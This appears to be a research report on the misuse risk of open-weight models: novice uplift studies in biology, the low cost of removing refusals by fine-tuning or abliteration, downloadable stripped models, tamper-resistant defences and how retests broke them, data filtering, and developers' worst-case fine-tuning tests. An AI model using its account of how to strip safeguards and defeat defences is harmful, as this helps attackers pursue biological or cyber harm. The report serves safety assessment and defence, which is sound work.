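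Repeated attempts are the simplest of these improvements. If a model makes m attempts at a challenge and c of them succeed, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. With 3 successes in 12 attempts, the chance is 25 per cent for one attempt and 84 per cent for five. Wei and colleagues found that extra attempts and extra steps both helped, though each addition helped less than the one before.

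Repeated sampling helps an attacker only if something identifies the successful attempt. A flag does so immediately. Five different laboratory procedures are much less useful to someone who cannot tell which one works, because testing all five takes time and materials. The lack of a check makes biology hard to train for, and it also limits the gains from repeated sampling.

A fine-tuned model may look much better than the original only because the original was tested without tools and given only one attempt. Testing both with the same tools and the same number of attempts would show a developer how much the training added.

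### What a model's help is worth to a novice

A model that scores well in biology is dangerous only if it helps someone do more than they could without it. Researchers call this gain uplift, and they measure it by comparing people given a model with people given only the internet.

The uplift is large on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 57 people with little experience of biology worked on eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with access to models were about four times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The study was only partly randomised, since ten participants alternated between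 working with and without a model.

The models often did better alone than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the novices using the models poorly. These users might have gained more from learning to ask better questions than from having a better-trained model.

The results were very different when people had to do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with or without AI models. The participants received no training for the tasks, which together resembled the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

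With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and there were signs of one. On growing cells, 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with models reached the stage. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so access may instead have made success less likely.

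The participants' experience helps explain the gap between written and practical work. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

Fine-tuning could in principle make a model's answers more accurate, which might have helped with the sequence task. It would be less help to a person who cannot keep cells alive. A better model may therefore most help people who already have laboratory training and lack only some specialist knowledge, but neither trial tested such people.

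Both trials used models from 2025, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, including open-weight ones, so their results are a poor upper limit on how much a current model could help a novice. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards even to models released in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Neither trial compared a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, so the effect of fine-tuning on what people can do in a laboratory remains unmeasured.

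## Removing safeguards and making them harder to remove

Most of the safeguards in an open-weight model are refusals, which anyone with the weights can remove for very little money. Label-free methods barely change that cost, but they matter more afterward, when an attacker tries to get better answers from the model that no longer refuses. A developer can make this harder by keeping dangerous material out of the pre-training data, so that the model has less of that knowledge to draw on, but a user can still supply the missing information in the prompt.

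### The price of removing refusals

The best-known early result comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction, and cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless datasets also weakened safeguards, though by less. In *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs* (2024), Yi and colleagues then found that an attacker does not have to collect the harmful examples by hand.

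People no longer have to train a model to remove its safeguards. A technique called abliteration edits the weights directly to suppress refusals, and free software now automates it. The process can take just a few minutes, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in the same report that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist, but now anyone with a $400 laptop can do it.

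A laptop at that price can hold only a fairly small model, and larger ones cost more to modify. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost for GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, at about $1,200. This is one blogger's figure and may be fairly inaccurate. It is slightly more than the $1,000 each individual had in the earlier worked example, and a small fraction of the teams' $50,000.

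GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone removed them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the model for Anthropic and got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's models when their safeguards were on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, so it has an interest in this comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had reservations about the previous version, rating its performance on safeguards and security as mixed in the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

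Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly, did so in 56. An attacker who removes GLM-5.3's refusals therefore gets a model nearly as skilled as Mythos Preview at this task, without having to teach it how to build such attacks.

### Closed models with fine-tuning services

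The 2023 experiment also gives a reason not to single out open weights, because the model whose safeguards it removed was closed. Any company that lets customers fine-tune its models gives them a way to weaken the safeguards. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point and adds that misuse of fine-tuning services can be difficult to monitor.

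However, the company keeps the controls it would lose by publishing the weights. It can also reject suspicious training data and test the modified model before the customer uses it. If researchers find that ten examples are enough to remove the refusals, the company can change its service for everybody at once.

The objection holds for companies that use few of these controls. A closed model with a poorly supervised fine-tuning service may be almost as exposed as an open one while the service runs. Developers comparing an open release with a closed one should therefore check which controls the closed service has and how well they work.

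### Larger models have more to expose

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much more dangerous models become without their refusals. They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. For each model they calculated

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

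Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless in themselves but draw on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the stripped model and the original.

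Removing the refusals left accuracy almost unchanged. On the biology questions, it ranged from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent for the largest. Compliance rose from under 5 per cent in most of the original models to as much as 95 per cent. If both the smallest and the largest model went from 5 to 95 per cent, the results would be:

| Llama model | Accuracy | Capability with refusals | Capability without refusals | Safety gap |
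|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The two models look almost equally safe with their refusals intact, so a developer who tested only those versions would miss most of the difference between them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI avoided this mistake by training away gpt-oss's refusals for its own tests.

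Each question has four options, so a model that always complied but guessed every answer would still score about 0.25 on this measure. Guessing inflates the small models' scores most. Correcting for it lowers the smallest model's accuracy from 55 to 40 per cent and the largest's from 85 to 80, which makes the largest model about twice as accurate as the smallest, rather than one and a half times. The formula also assumes that a model answers harmful questions as accurately as harmless ones, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge could overstate the danger. They caution that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern, and that none of their models had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

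Removing a model's refusals may make its answers slightly worse. After fine-tuning, an AI judge rated the Llama models' answers to trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower than before, with smaller losses in the larger models. Editing the weights directly, known as abliteration, had almost no effect on quality. That may be one reason for its popularity. A US counterterrorism research centre told Michigan Public that abliterated models now outnumber models on Hugging Face whose refusals were removed in other ways.

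### Stripped models ready to download

Many people download a stripped model instead of making one. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. ThreatDown, a security company, counted 22 million downloads of more than 6,000 such models in a 30-day period. It also found that the number of new ones published per month rose from 75 in July 2025 to 822 in April 2026.

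These counts are hard to compare. Michigan Public gives over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026 and about 600 in 2024, which suggests tenfold growth. But the FAR.AI talk on open-weight models used a different search and put the total at about 7,000 in 2025. The number depends on the search terms, and one person may download the same model many times. ThreatDown's monthly figures are better evidence of growth because they come from a single method.

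Uploaders also strip safeguards from the strongest models available. By November 2026, Stokel-Walker had found stripped versions of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1. The creator of one GLM-5.3 version says it refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Nobody seems to have checked that figure independently, and a seller of unrestricted models has an incentive to understate it.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. A model without refusals does not necessarily break this rule, because its creator may not have designed it for those purposes. In early October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Other models marketed for the same use stayed up, and the company did not explain the difference when Stokel-Walker asked.

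Models that never refuse have legitimate uses besides investigating cyberattacks. Police, for example, may use them to simulate a terrorist plot. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Michigan Public that a few large companies should not decide what everyone may ask. He is also working to keep his tool available if Hugging Face starts removing the models.

In Stokel-Walker's article, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, is less worried about a criminal who can strip a model's safeguards than about a website that supplies stripped models to everyone.

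### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Refusals leave dangerous knowledge in the model, so some researchers have tried to remove it. Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model forget a dangerous subject while keeping the rest of its knowledge. One common approach pushes the model's internal activity towards random noise when it reads text about that subject, so that the later layers have nothing useful to work with. The training also keeps the activity on ordinary text as it was.

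Representation Noising (RepNoise) applies this idea to harmful requests. Its developers reported that a model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after an attacker fine-tuned it on 10,000 harmful examples.

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), adds a second stage. After making the model unlearn the subject, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. The aim is to make an attacker do more training to recover the knowledge. Fine-tuning itself remains possible, because anyone who downloads the weights can change them.

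Researchers usually measure this resistance in steps, each one an update of the weights. Refusal training fails after a few steps, while TAR resists hundreds, according to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. TAR's developers had once claimed that it resisted as many as 5,000.

However, a defence that lasts ten times as many steps may add very little to an attacker's costs. In a later experiment on a model with about 7 billion parameters, roughly 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips. At that rate, 100 steps take about ten minutes and 1,000 take less than two hours.

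### Why durability tests have misled

Qi and colleagues reran the published attacks on RepNoise and TAR and found that both defences were much weaker than they had appeared. The original RepNoise test always used the training examples in the same order, so the researchers first shuffled them and ran each attack five times. In two attack settings, the most successful of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

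Qi and colleagues got a similar result for TAR on the biology questions from WMDP. The protected model started at about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy only to about 45 per cent. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each raised accuracy above 60 per cent, close to the original model's score.

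An average over several runs would not reveal the problem either, because an attacker can discard the failures and keep the best model. In a hypothetical example where a defence stops 80 per cent of attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker would succeed within five attempts about two-thirds of the time. Attackers who kept trying until they succeeded would spend $250 on average. An attacker who is removing safeguards can also recognise a success easily, by asking the model a few forbidden questions.

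Both groups of developers knew that their results varied. *Representation Noising* (2024) gives an example of the defence surviving three passes through the harmful data with one random seed (the number that determines the order of the examples and other chance events) but failing after a single pass with another. Its developers left averages over seeds out of their main results for this reason. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the TAR paper, confirms that the outcome of a 1,000-step attack depends on the order of the data.

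Test results for these defences can still depend on the random seed. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), RepNoise at first seemed to beat a newer defence called BECON in two tests, which the researchers then repeated with two more seeds. In one test, RepNoise's harmfulness scores across the three seeds were about 16, 44 and 37 (lower is better), while BECON's stayed between 24 and 28. RepNoise beat BECON only with the first seed.

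Qi and colleagues also found that widely used training software broke the defences more reliably than the developers' own attack code did. A small change to the training schedule made the attack on TAR succeed consistently. TAR had worked partly by making the first few steps of training unstable, which ruined some attacks but did not remove the knowledge. This kind of defence fails once an attacker finds settings that keep training stable.

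The test format also affected the scores. The first public version of TAR scored about 25 per cent on the biology questions in a plain format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions as ordinary chat messages and read the model's full answers, it scored above 45 per cent. No one had retrained the model, so it must still have had the knowledge it had supposedly unlearned.

TAR's developers then released a second version without this weakness, but it often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. The table shows its percentage scores on several general tests.

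| Test | Original Llama 3 model | Second version of TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |

The protected model was worse at almost everything and more willing to answer harmful requests unrelated to biology. A developer would be unlikely to release such a model, so any test of a safeguard has to measure how much it worsens the model for ordinary users.

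Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence has withstood. They compare this to the rating of safes. A TL-15 safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and nobody takes the rating to mean it is unbreakable.

Such a statement would need to cover more than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate prompts or the model's internal activity with far fewer resources. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) identifies a more basic mistake in many defences, which assume that an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour and so try to make that learning difficult. A pre-trained model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and bringing it out may be easier than teaching the model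 something new, which is the task these defences make harder.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid having to remove knowledge from a model by keeping it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One was trained on all of the data. For the others, a program searched the data for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the main pre-training data and 9 per cent of the data for a later phase. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the later phase and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

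The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, including school and college biology. On the dangerous subject, they scored close to chance when they judged each possible answer separately, but did better when they saw all four options together. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because models can sometimes eliminate wrong options without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46 per cent on the original test, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

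The filtered models substantially resisted learning the missing material when fine-tuned on 24,453 scientific documents about the subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after pre-training, often failed within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning and seldom lasted beyond several hundred.

Filtering also means that an attacker may have to spend far more on documents than on computing. The 17 hours on two chips mentioned earlier come from this experiment and would cost about $136 at an assumed $4 per chip per hour, which wouldn't stop anyone who could do the training. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble suitable documents. They also say that nobody yet knows how much a better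 collection would speed up the attack.

This obstacle may shrink as AI improves. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that once a model can do the engineering to get around a safeguard, tamper resistance mostly just raises the attacker's expenses. A capable model could also help find and sort the documents. An attacker might even get the missing material from an unfiltered model, though anyone with access to such a model might simply use it instead.

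The table compares the defences by what they leave in the weights and what an attacker needs to overcome them.

| Safeguard | What stays in the weights | Fine-tuning it withstands | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Nearly all the knowledge | A few steps | A few examples, or none |
| Unlearning | Much of the knowledge, but suppressed | Usually dozens to hundreds of steps | A little more training |
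| TAR | Much of the knowledge, but suppressed | Hundreds of steps in some runs, far fewer in others | Several attempts with different settings |
| Filtered pre-training data | Little of the targeted knowledge | Up to 10,000 steps | A large collection of relevant text |

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on false information about the subject, on the theory that false knowledge would be harder to correct than missing knowledge. This didn't improve on filtering, and the false documents sometimes even raised the models' scores.

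Filtering has worked only for specialised knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, but the resulting models did not resist fine-tuning any more consistently than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method, and those facts come from a small share of documents, whereas it can be abusive or obliging without any particular knowledge. Hacking knowledge would probably also be hard to filter, because much of it is ordinary programming, and a model without it would be of little use to programmers.

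### When the user supplies the information

Filtering removed particular facts from the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested, but not the general skill of understanding a scientific text, which a useful model needs. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them in two ways. The closed-book version contained only the question. The open-book version also included the abstract containing the answer, and the filtered models performed well on it.

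Many AI systems can now search the web, so the user may not even have to find the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without a model, which limits how much the model adds. This argument is good when the answer is a single fact in a single paper, but weaker when the user needs help understanding a difficult paper or combining several, which the model can do with its general abilities.

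Circuit breaking partly fills this gap. It is a form of unlearning that disrupts a model's internal activity when the model processes a forbidden subject. Models with this safeguard often failed the open-book questions even when given the answer. Combining it with filtering also made models more resistant to attacks that manipulate their prompts or internal activity. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the relevant text.

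### What this means for label-free methods

A label-free method can only work with what is already in the weights, unless another model provides the training signal. Refusal training removes none of this, so an attacker can cheaply remove the refusals and then use majority voting or a similar method to make the answers more accurate, provided the model already tends towards the right ones. Label-free methods do not reliably remove refusals themselves, since majority-vote training made some models in Khattar and colleagues' experiments refuse more.

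Filtering the training data leaves label-free fine-tuning much less to improve. Suppose a filtered model knows nothing that would help it with a question and is equally likely to choose any of four options. However many times it answers, the option it chooses most often will be right only a quarter of the time on average, and rewarding self-certainty would work no better. The attacker has to get the missing knowledge from somewhere else, and label-free fine-tuning doesn't make it easier to find.

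In the closest test of this reasoning, another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This required no labels and no material on dangerous biology. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned in the models with circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores did not change, as one would expect if circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept the models from learning it.

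Unlike majority voting and ICM, however, training on Wikipedia involves no questions about the dangerous subject and no rewards for particular answers. O'Brien and colleagues did not try those two methods on their filtered models, so the claim that filtering protects against them is still an inference, though well supported.

The inference may also hold less well for stronger models. A filtered model still knows general biology, and if it reasons well enough, it might use that knowledge to work out some of the missing facts. A label-free method could then make those correct deductions more frequent. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to settle this. Even the unfiltered one answered only about 50 per cent of the biology questions correctly, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train any of the models to hold conversations or carry out tasks.

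A direct test would be fairly simple, because O'Brien and colleagues have published both the filtered models and the unfiltered one. Researchers could apply the same label-free method to each and compare the improvement. A large gain in the unfiltered model and none in the filtered ones would support the inference. If no model improved, the result would be weak evidence either way, since these methods often fail on weak models regardless of their training data.

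## Fine-tuning a model for harm before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to make the model dangerous, as an attacker would. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in August 2025, and the model stayed below the High capability level in the company's safety policy. Label-free methods would probably not have changed that result, because OpenAI could afford labels and the model still did not reach High. But no open release of 2026 seems to have come with an equally thorough test, and after a weaker test, later training is more likely to make a model more dangerous than the test indicated.

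### The attacker OpenAI imagined

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and who can collect data on the dangerous subject. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could give it substantial further training. OpenAI's researchers played the attacker, training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with the system the company uses to train its own reasoning models.

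The researchers wanted to know whether fine-tuning could take gpt-oss to High capability. In biology, a model has High capability if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers tested biology and cybersecurity but left out the policy's third category, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was not close to High there and they thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

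One part of the training removed refusals. Afterwards, the model refused close to 0 per cent of unsafe requests and kept its score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. The researchers evaluated this version separately to see what further training added.

The other part tried to make the model more skilled. For biology, the researchers trained it to search the web while it worked and gave it questions from public and internal datasets. They also had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, plant errors in a set of laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. In early trials, the model had trailed human experts most at finding such errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

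### Results in biology

The released model's refusals had hidden much of its capability. On Gryphon Free Response, a set of long questions about the stages of making a biological threat, it scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model did better than the experts, who scored about 20 per cent.

The table compares the fine-tuned model with experts and with o3, which OpenAI had judged below High. The expert scores come from the paper and from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which OpenAI published with the weights.

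| Test | Task | Against human experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about biological threats | Above their level of about 20% | Lower |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is hard to find in print | Above a strong individual (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA | Work out what went wrong in a published protocol | Below 54% | Lower |
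| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for unpublished procedures | Below 36.4% | Lower |

For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures they had used and could not find online, then described what happens when someone performs a step wrongly. The final set has 52 procedures with three questions each. Because the answers are not on the internet, a model cannot do well just by remembering them or looking them up, so the low scores are more convincing than they would be on a public test.

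The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss clearly outperformed all three only on TroubleshootingBench, where the original version also did. On the other tests, its lead over the best of the three was small or within the margin of error. OpenAI used this comparison as a further argument for release.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In its wider assessment, which included experts questioning the model by hand, SecureBio rated it below o3 in reliability and depth.

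Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. The extra biology questions, the part of the training where labels matter, therefore seem to have contributed less. The researchers also had the model answer a question many times and took the most common answer. This did not raise the score on Tacit Knowledge, the only test for which they reported it.

### The effect of less biology data

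OpenAI had tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of dangerous biology during pre-training by filtering out harmful material and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To find out whether the cut had worked, the researchers removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. The two models then did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had apparently not reduced gpt-oss's ability in biology.

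O'Brien and colleagues succeeded in filtering out dangerous knowledge, which seems to conflict with this result, but their strictest filter removed every flagged document instead of half of them. Training data with half as much biology will still contain most well-known facts many times, so a model can probably still learn them. The comparison with o4-mini was also not controlled, since the models could differ in other ways.

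The researchers suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by quickly training gpt-oss on more biology text. That conclusion is fair for ordinary biology but less secure for the material that the filter removed entirely. The researchers themselves list restoring those documents as one way that the model's scores might be raised.

### Results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and ended three points below o3's. On five simulated computer networks, where an attack requires a sequence of linked steps, no model completed an attack without hints.

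Removing refusals and browsing the web, which had helped most in biology, helped little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent.

Most of the fine-tuned gpt-oss model's mistakes had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too soon. The researchers were not surprised that a few hundred hacking challenges added so little, because gpt-oss had already had extensive training in this kind of work before release.

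They tried other methods as well. They fine-tuned the model on successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, and they had it propose several next steps and pick the best. No method added more than four percentage points. They then estimated what an attacker could gain by simply trying again, using the formula

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but if it is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75 per cent on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. An attacker can make that many attempts when searching a private copy of some software, but making them on a live system would probably get the attacker detected.

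### METR's review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before release. It limited them to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request.

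METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting 9, while METR counted 8 adopted and one partly addressed. The recommendations led to improvements. For example, METR asked for training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors. OpenAI also corrected an early version of ProtocolQA that had made models look better than they were.

METR had good reason to concentrate on ProtocolQA. It was the only one of the four biology tests then in use on which o3 had not beaten the expert standard, so whether a model counted as High could depend heavily on its 108 questions. The reviewers also suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information.

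OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High capability. The company told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. The fine-tuned model trailed the experts on ProtocolQA, but outsiders cannot work out how much better it would have had to be for OpenAI to decide differently.

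METR also did not assess what a better-resourced actor could do. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. The start-up may mean no harm, but an attacker could begin with those weights and would need much less money.

### What the study may have missed

Several limitations would make the test understate what an attacker could achieve. The training sets were small and left out important skills. For example, the hacking challenges included many cryptography problems but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also gave the model fairly simple tools, although other studies had got better results by dividing the work among several cooperating copies of a model. Finally, an attacker has years to improve on the method, whereas OpenAI had to finish before releasing the model.

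OpenAI did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so the comparison understates what attackers could already do with those models. This exaggerates the lead of gpt-oss, so it does not weaken OpenAI's claim that the release added little. However, the study cannot show how dangerous the existing models were.

Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some scores were uncertain by several percentage points. The study gives reasonably good evidence that a skilled team could not turn gpt-oss into a High-capability model with the methods of mid-2025. It provides weaker evidence about newer methods and none about newer models, many of which are much more capable.

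### Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American company that sells a fine-tuning service, released Inkling in July 2026 and Inkling-Small two weeks later. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study "to elicit worst-case capabilities". FAR.AI looked for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage, while Scale AI and Handshake AI tested for other kinds of misuse and examined how the models treat vulnerable users.

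The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its tests of dangerous skills on them. The fine-tuned versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that removing the safeguards would not add a material new risk.

This test is narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines does not describe any attempt to train the models in biology or hacking, so its study shows what they could do once they stopped refusing, but not how much more capable an attacker could make them. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) accurately calls the altered versions "refusal-suppressed". Neither that card nor the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives scores for those versions, so readers cannot check the company's judgement that they were comparable to other models.

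Thinking Machines could easily have gone further, since customising models is its business. It may have thought this unnecessary for a model that was weaker than the leading ones, because an attacker who wanted to train a model to hack could start from a stronger one. That argument depends on which other models people can already download.

### Other open releases of 2026

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in two stages of training and removed it from both, while keeping general programming tasks. Moonshot then compared the resulting model with a similar version trained on the full data.

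The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version 81.0 per cent. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

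Few developers publish a comparison like this, and it is useful evidence about filtering. But it does not show how easily someone could restore the lost skill. To test that, Moonshot would have had to fine-tune the filtered model on security tasks and measure how quickly its score returned to 90.5 per cent.

Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. It announced the model in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security companies had access during that time. A delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it does not make refusals harder to remove.

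Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) compares Ergo with other models on programming and office work. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon's safety assessment of an earlier closed model, found Nova safe to release with its existing protections, which were refusals, content filters and continuous monitoring. Amazon cannot use the same reasoning for Ergo, because people who download the weights can run them without the filters or monitoring.

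A search in early December 2026 found no published tests of modified weights for Ergo or DeepSeek V4.1. The developers may have run such tests privately, and Ergo had been out for only a few days. The table shows what the companies have made public, with gpt-oss for comparison.

| Model | Test of the released model | Test with refusals removed | Test after training in dangerous skills |
|---|---|---|---|
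| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small (July 2026) | Yes | Yes, without detailed scores | None described |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Yes, in cybersecurity | None found | None found, though its ordinary training included hacking practice |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Yes, in cybersecurity | None found | Only a comparison with an unfiltered version |
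| DeepSeek V4.1 (2026) | None found from DeepSeek, but Moonshot tested the Flash version's hacking | None found | None found |
| Ergo (December 2026) | General ability only | None found | None found |

Governments have filled part of the gap. UK AISI tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and British and American agencies also examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. In the hardest part of one test, which required full control of a browser component, K3 succeeded on none of 41 tasks, while the best models in the comparison averaged 20. NIST, the American standards agency, cautions that its estimate of K3's overall hacking skill is unusually uncertain because it comes from that test alone.

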